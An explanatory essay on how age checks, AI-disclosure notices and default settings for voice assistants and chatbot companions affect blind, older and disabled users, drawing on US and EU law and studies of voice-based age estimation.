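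California relies mainly on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store. This is probably easier for a blind adult, who would not have to photograph anything for each new chatbot. A company that doesn't determine ages must apply the children's protections to everybody, and can't relax the default settings until it knows a user is an adult. On such a service, a blind adult could reach the two-hour limit while sorting a week's post.

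General disability law may already require companies to make age checks accessible, but it would be better to write this requirement into the rules on age checks. Otherwise, a user may have to bring a complaint or lawsuit to find out whether the general law applies.

### Notices that people can hear

New York's companion law requires companies to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Companies can give the notice "either verbally or in writing".

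That choice matters to people who depend on listening, because a talking companion could display the notice on a screen that a blind user never sees. The notice must also be "clear and conspicuous", and a court might decide that text on a speaking device is neither. Requiring the notice in the same form as the conversation, or in braille on request, would settle the question.

In California, a company must give a similar notice to users of any age if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. A very lifelike companion on a phone line would therefore need a notice, while one with a metallic voice might not. The law allows the lifelike voice as long as the company gives the notice.

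California also requires companies to remind minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Adam's Law replaces this rule with periodic notices in a format suitable for children. The old rule appears to end on 1 January 2027 and the new one to begin on 1 July, so neither may apply for six months. Companies could keep giving the old reminder until July.

The replacement is a little more promising for accessibility. Controls must be "accessible and clear" enough for children and parents to find, understand and use, and companies must test them with representative samples of both every two years. These requirements don't mention disability, so a company might test only sighted families. Testing with blind children and parents would quickly reveal a warning that is shown but not spoken.

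### European rules on vulnerability and accessibility

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act does not forbid companions or toys for a particular age group.

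A humanlike voice alone would not break this rule. Experiments so far give little reason to think it seriously distorts behaviour, and a regulator would also have to show that it exploited a vulnerability. The rule fits more extreme cases, such as the example the European Commission gave when it proposed the act in 2021, a toy with a voice assistant that encouraged children to do something dangerous. Another plausible case would be a toy that used a clone of a mother's voice to push a child into harmful behaviour.

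The ban depends on harm rather than group membership, so it takes no useful product away from disabled people. But it gives companies and parents less certainty, because proving that a teddy bear with a chatbot distorted a child's behaviour could take years, while anyone can tell whether the bear contains a chatbot.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with AI. Providers can omit the notice when this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances, so a plainly mechanical voice could make a notice unnecessary, as in California. A young child or someone with dementia could still not realize that the voice is AI, although the act's preamble calls for considering vulnerable groups if a system is also meant for them.

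The AI Act is clearer about accessibility than the American laws are. The notice must reach people by their first interaction, be easy to distinguish, and meet "the applicable accessibility requirements". However, other laws set those requirements, and they may not cover every device that talks.

The most important of these is the European Accessibility Act, which took effect for new products and services on 28 June 2025. It covers computers, smartphones, e-readers, consumer banking and online shopping, among other things. Covered products must provide information through more than one sense, so a phone can't rely on a picture alone to convey anything essential. A talking chatbot that a bank uses to serve customers must be accessible as part of the bank's service. The Act doesn't list plush toys, so it is less clear which accessibility requirements would apply to a toy's AI notice.

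The accessibility act also requires e-readers to offer text-to-speech, and products that use sound to offer volume control and ways to make the audio clearer. None of these rules requires a natural voice. But if a government ordered every AI voice to pass through a ring modulator, and some people could no longer follow the speech, that could conflict with the rules' aim. A company could reduce that risk by letting users turn the effect off.

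### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes. By June 2026, there was also a federal bill on AI toys, while a Maryland bill on them had died, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

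Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it. For now, a 14-year-old's protections depend on the state they live in. A federal law could make protections uniform, but it could also replace stronger state rules with weaker ones.

A notice every 30 minutes would burden listeners much more than New York's notice every three hours. Someone who kept an assistant on through an eight-hour working day would hear about 16 notices, compared with three under the New York rule, counting the one at the start. An adult who has used a screen reader for years gains nothing from the 13 extra notices.

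### Settings that companies chose themselves

Some companies restricted minors' use before these laws required it. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. Parents who linked their account to a teenager's could set quiet hours and turn off memory, image generation or voice mode. Voice mode stayed on unless a parent turned it off, and the controls had no setting for a plainer voice.

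A worried parent could therefore remove speech but not make it less humanlike. A sighted teenager might then type instead. A blind teenager could still use the written chat with a screen reader, which would at least have a familiar, machine-like voice, but would lose the quick spoken exchange and the ability to talk about what the camera sees.

In 2025, Google began offering its Gemini chatbot to under-13s whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, its parental-control service. Access was on by default, but parents could switch it off. Character.AI was stricter and ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, whether spoken or written.

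These choices all concern access to a product or function. None tests whether teenagers could keep speech and its practical uses with a voice that sounds less like a friend. New York's features law may push companies toward such voices if the state's attorney general decides that sighs and breaths count as signs of life.

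## Choosing defaults by age, by situation or by the user

Many people keep whatever setting a product starts with. In an organ-donation study described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default, and 42% when it was not. When they had to choose with nothing preselected, 79% agreed. In another study, 86% of new employees joined a pension plan when it was the default, and 50% when they had to pick it themselves.

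Later research has found smaller and less consistent effects. A meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, summarised by Columbia Business School, found that defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. That is a fairly large effect, but several studies found no significant effect and two found the reverse. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. People may also change a voice more readily than a pension plan, because they hear the voice every day.

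Teenagers seem to leave defaults alone too. According to PPC Land's *Meta's 13+ content shield goes global* (2026), Meta says that nine in ten teenagers with its Teen Accounts have kept the default content setting. Some may like the setting, and others may never have looked at it. A default can also stay on without working well. TIME describes a report that harmful content and unwanted messages were still reaching these accounts, though Meta disputed the report.

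### Defaults by age

Age is the best basis for a default when the product is made only for young children. A five-year-old can't weigh the risks of a talking toy, and an inspector can check the toy's settings before it is sold. Nobody has to work out the user's age, because the maker has already decided who the toy is for.

A general assistant has to estimate the user's age, and a smart speaker without a camera can use only the user's voice and words. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested AI models on recordings of American children aged 5 to 11. Between 2.5% and 42.5% of the answers placed the child over 13, depending on the model and the recordings.

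These errors add up if a child can try again. With various background noises, Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in 6.1% of its answers, but over 27 attempts per child it classified 19 of the 28 children as over 13 at least once. Stewart and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, accepting a speaker as over 13 only if the model both classified them that way and estimated their age as at least 13. That brought the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve tests, but in the worst case 23.6% of children passed at least once.

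The error rate also depends on how a product treats speakers whose age group the model refuses to classify. On one set of recordings, GPT-4o's error rate was 14.7% if the product treated those speakers as children and 80.1% if it treated them as adults.

All the children in these tests were under 13, so the results don't show how often the models would mistake an adult for a child. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) suggests that this could happen easily, and a grandmother practising a nursery rhyme might be put in child mode as a result. In the study, four older-sounding synthetic voices read lines written for a young child. GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs, and the best of the four systems gave an adult's age in only 19.

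An assistant may also fail to adapt to a child when the voice is the only clue to the user's age. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), an assistant's rate of unsafe answers varied by at most 3.8 percentage points across five synthetic voices, with no reliable difference between child and adult voices. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) warns that models which ignore the sound of a child's voice may give answers that are safe only for adults.

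Software can help by estimating age from a camera image of the face, but its estimates are rough near the age limits that matter. The average error is about 2.5 years around the ages of 16 to 18, according to a briefing by POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. Services that must keep out under-18s therefore often ask for more proof from anyone who looks under 25. In tests by the American standards institute NIST, the best algorithm wrongly passed about 1.7% of minors with that threshold, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The threshold also forces a 22-year-old to prove their age another way, even if the software estimates it correctly.

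Age estimates are less accurate for some groups than for others. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, found that accuracy varied with sex, image quality, region of birth and other factors. For people aged 18 to 24, one algorithm was off by 1.9 years on average with police mugshots, and another by 10.5 years with visa photographs. Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, found that two commercial tools labelled adults with Down syndrome as children more often than they did other adults. One tool put some people in their thirties in the 3–9 or 10–19 age group. In a test described in Eticas Foundation's *The Impact of Facial Recognition on People with Disabilities*, another algorithm estimated the ages of some women with Down syndrome as low as five or eight. *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read* points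 out that nobody has measured such errors for disabled people as rigorously as NIST has for other groups.

ChatGPT predicts users' ages from how they use their accounts, including what they discuss and at what times of day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times took about 12% of minors for adults. When the system is unsure, it treats the user as under 18, according to OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. They need a live selfie or a photo of an identity document to leave it, as OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains. Some object on privacy grounds, and a blind adult may have trouble taking either picture.

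A special default for older adults is much harder to justify. In the largest comparison, adding a voice affected Baby Boomers no more than younger people, although the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Memory loss, inexperience and isolation are better reasons for concern than age. A rule that gave everyone over 65 a robotic voice would annoy many healthy people and fail to protect a 58-year-old with early dementia.

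### Defaults by situation

An assistant could instead change its behaviour based on what is at stake. It might chat freely about films, check with the user before a payment, read a medicine dose twice and avoid acting like a friend when somebody is distressed. In an emergency, it should give the urgent instruction first and leave out any long notice. This approach treats people of different ages alike when they face the same risk, and it spares adults from hearing warnings when they only want a bus timetable.

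The assistant has to recognise the situation, though. Words such as "milligrams" make some medical questions obvious, but others contain no such clue. Emotional situations are harder to recognise, because users may say cheerful things without sounding cheerful.

Bartelds and colleagues tested four real-time voice systems on calls in which the words and the tone conflicted. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five runs. They also approved a bank transfer in 19 of 20 runs when the caller sounded frightened. Three of the four could recognize distress or fear in a speaker's voice when asked directly, but they didn't use this when deciding what to do.

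The researchers' instruction not to act on words alone helped protect the frightened caller's money but did little for the crying caller. With it, three systems stopped the transfer in at least four of five runs. The crying caller still lost the connection in all but one of 20 runs. The voices were synthetic and each system had only five runs per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a company should not assume that an assistant will detect distress just because it processes audio.

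False alarms are also a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks 50 questions a day and two are risky. A detector that catches 90% of risky questions and wrongly flags 5% of the others would give an average of 1.8 useful warnings and 2.4 unnecessary ones a day. Because most of the warnings would be unnecessary, the user might start to ignore them all.

Changing the voice by situation could also confuse listeners. A sudden switch to a robotic voice for medical answers would give them a less familiar voice just when they most needed to catch every word, and someone with dementia might think a new person had entered the room. It would be safer to keep the voice the same and vary the warnings and checks.

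### Letting the user choose

People who listen to synthetic voices all day know things about them that designers don't. In Podsiadło and Chahar's focus groups, blind users explained why, for menus, a voice that starts instantly matters more than one that sounds human. A single "accessibility" default would overlook both this need and the needs of someone who recently lost their sight and wants a gentler voice.

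Older people can be just as specific about what they want. González-González, Violant-Holz and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Ethical and Inclusive Voice Assistants Through Co-creation with Older Adults*, ran online design sessions with a small group in Spain who were already good with computers and phones. Participants found Alexa's answers rigid and wanted more natural, fluent conversation. They also wanted to control what the device recorded, and one wanted a way to tell it to stop listening during private conversations.

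One participant said their father would want a reminder to name the pill instead of calling it "the blood pressure pill", because the family constantly struggled to avoid mixing up pills. In this case, remembering personal details could make an assistant safer. When the group discussed possible threats, the same participant worried that people might over-rely on an assistant that told them which pill to take, and that a fault in it might go unnoticed for a while.

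These participants asked for conversation that adapts to them, which doesn't necessarily require a voice that breathes or sighs. Their skills also make them a poor guide to what a person with dementia or a first-time user would want. One participant, who ran a Down syndrome association, thought an assistant could give residents of a supervised flat their daily tasks, but the residents did not take part.

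Letting users choose the voice has two main weaknesses. Research on defaults suggests that many people will never open the settings. Others may choose without knowing how the voice affects them, as seemed to happen in Dubiel and colleagues' meal experiment. Listeners are the best judges of which voice is clear and comfortable, but they may not be able to tell which one leads to fewer mistakes.

An assistant could reduce the first problem by asking people to choose during setup. In the organ-donation study, people who had to choose agreed to donate almost as often as people who were donors by default. The assistant could read the same sentence in two or three voices and ask which is easiest to follow. A blind user could answer aloud without having to find a menu.

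### When a machine-like voice costs more than it saves

Suppose 1,000 listeners each ask an assistant one question about a medicine, and it gives 900 the right instruction and 100 a wrong one. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Of 1,000 people, 100 get wrong advice and 900 get right advice. Of the 100, 60 follow the wrong advice when the voice is humanlike and 50 when it is machine-like, so switching to the machine-like voice prevents ten mistakes. But that voice is a little harder to understand, so the share of people who mishear right advice rises from 2% to 3%, which adds nine mistakes among the 900. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the net benefit of switching is one fewer mistake.

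The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *w* be the share of advice that is wrong, *r* the fall in the share of wrong advice that people follow, and *m* the rise in the share of right instructions that they mishear. Let *H* be the average harm from following wrong advice and *C* the average harm from mishearing right advice. The switch is worthwhile if

*w* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *w*) × *m* × *C*

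The left side is the average harm avoided per user, and the right side is the average harm from lost comprehension. If both mistakes are equally harmful, *r* has to be more than nine times *m* when one answer in ten is wrong, and more than 49 times *m* when one in fifty is wrong. As assistants become more accurate, it gets harder to justify a voice that people understand less well.

| Invented case, per 1,000 listeners | Wrong advice no longer followed | Right instructions newly misheard | Change in mistakes |
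|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance falls 10 points, mishearing rises 1 point | 10 | 9 | 1 fewer |
| Over-reliance falls 1 point, mishearing rises 1 point | 1 | 9 | 8 more |
| Over-reliance falls 10 points, mishearing rises 3 points | 10 | 27 | 17 more |
| Over-reliance falls 10 points, both voices equally clear | 10 | 0 | 10 fewer |

In the second row, the voice has almost no effect on behaviour, so switching to the machine-like voice confuses more people than it protects. That may be close to the truth for many adults. In the symptom-checker experiment, people switched to a contradicting diagnosis about three percentage points more often with the humanlike voice. If the effect were the same for wrong advice, the machine-like voice would protect three people and confuse nine. However, the plausible range for that experiment ran from −7 to 15 points, and at 15 the machine-like voice would protect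 more people than it confused.

Mishearing isn't always as harmful as following bad advice. Someone who knows they missed a word can ask for it again and lose only a few seconds. Mishearing is dangerous when the listener doesn't realise it has happened, such as when they hear "fifty" for "fifteen".

The formula also leaves out a harm that could be larger than either of the others. If a machine-like voice made people ten points less likely to follow advice, whether right or wrong, ten people would avoid a mistake, but 90 would ignore a right instruction. The switch would then be justified only if following wrong advice were more than nine times as harmful as ignoring right advice, even if the voice were perfectly clear. A warning given only with doubtful answers avoids much of this harm.

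The result can differ between listeners using the same device. For an experienced screen-reader user, a familiar robotic voice may *reduce* mishearing, so the switch could help in both ways. For a person with hearing loss, a metallic effect might greatly increase mishearing.

### Four hard cases

A blind eight-year-old may need protection as a child and may also need speech for nearly everything. An age-based default could sensibly prevent the assistant from engaging in romantic role-play or pleading with the child to stay. It would do harm if it also slowed the speech, limited camera descriptions or cut the child off in the middle of a worksheet after an hour. The child can say which voice is easiest to follow, but a parent should decide whether the assistant may hold long personal conversations. The right default also depends on the situation, since reading a worksheet aloud calls for fewer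 reminders than a long talk about loneliness.

Age is a poor guide to whether a man of 80 has dementia or hearing loss. If he has both, a voice he chose a year ago may no longer suit him, and he may forget a warning before he acts. A machine-like voice might remind him that a machine is speaking, or it might just be harder to hear. To find out, someone he trusts could play him the same short instruction in two voices, ask him to repeat it and ask who he thinks is talking. He should still have a say in which voice is used. Questions about his medicine should go to a carer or pharmacist where possible, because changing the voice will not make up for a forgotten dose.

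A blind expert who wants 500 words a minute needs the assistant to keep to that speed in every mode. Age rules would affect the expert only if the system mistook them for a teenager. A situation-based rule that slowed all medical answers would be irritating, though repeating just the dose could be useful. Warnings should play at the user's chosen speed, at which 12 words take about a second and a half. Skill at fast listening doesn't help anyone notice that the AI has misread a label, so the expert still needs a way to check.

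A kitchen speaker may hear a six-year-old, a blind parent and a visiting grandfather within a few minutes. It could guess who is talking, but Stewart and colleagues' results suggest that over dozens of requests a day it would sometimes mistake the child for an adult. Treating everybody as a child would avoid this mistake but might take useful functions away from the blind parent. Choosing defaults by situation works better here, because advice not to mix two cleaning products suits every listener. The speaker should also keep private memories out of shared use, or the child might hear about the parent's medical appointment.

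### Separate controls for voice, wording, memory and warnings

These cases suggest combining the three approaches. A company could limit a few social features for children, play warnings depending on the situation, and let users choose how the assistant sounds. To do this, it would have to stop bundling voice, wording, memory and warnings into a single "safe mode".

| Control | Possible starting setting | Who could change it |
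|---|---|---|
| Voice | Clear, with natural phrasing but no added breaths or sighs | The user at any age, with help if wanted |
| Wording | Polite, with no claims of feelings and no pleas to stay | Adults, or a parent within legal limits |
| Memory | Access needs and practical facts, but not confidences | Adults, or a parent together with the child |
| Warnings | Brief and spoken, for risky or doubtful answers | Users could choose the form and length |

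The default voice keeps the features that help people understand speech and leaves out those that mainly make a machine seem alive. The user could still pick a more expressive voice for stories or a robotic one for work.

However defaults are chosen, a safety mode would never be allowed to lock access settings such as speech speed, volume, a familiar clear voice, repetition, braille output and descriptions from the camera. Time limits would apply to companionship but not to these functions. The assistant would also keep a record that a user is blind, even if it deleted all other personal information the user had given it.

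ChatGPT's parental controls already have separate switches for Voice Mode and saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. If a parent turns Voice Mode off, the teenager can't turn it back on while the accounts are linked, but either of them can unlink the accounts. A blind teenager who needed Voice Mode might unlink the accounts to get it back, which would also remove other parental controls such as quiet hours. If speech stayed available as an access setting, the teenager would have one less reason to unlink them.

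Four controls with several options each could confuse the people they are meant to protect, and many would never change them. Asking two or three questions aloud at setup would help, but the starting settings would then matter a great deal, and companies that earn more when people talk for longer may choose settings that suit the company.

The controls also affect each other. For example, wording that never uses "I" might weaken spoken warnings, and an assistant with no memory can't detect that its user has misheard the same pill name three times. A company would have to test many combinations of controls.

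A child who pretended to be blind to escape restrictions would gain little, because access settings change how the assistant communicates, not whether it will discuss sex or pretend to be a girlfriend. Camera descriptions are a harder case, since a child could point the camera at something unsuitable. Content filters would have to deal with that, as they would for a sighted child.

It is also unclear who should control a teenager's memory setting. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a hypothetical parent who has years of a 16-year-old's conversations with a virtual companion deleted against the teenager's wishes. Letting parents limit new memories, but not secretly erase old ones, might be a fair compromise, though a less suitable one if the old conversations were causing the harm.

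Some adults will resent warnings that they can shorten but not remove, while a relative of someone with dementia may think the scheme leaves too much to the user. Nobody has tested the whole combination. A company could start with a trial that compares it with a single safe mode, measuring how often people follow wrong advice and how often they mishear correct instructions. The trial should include enough blind and older users to report their results separately.
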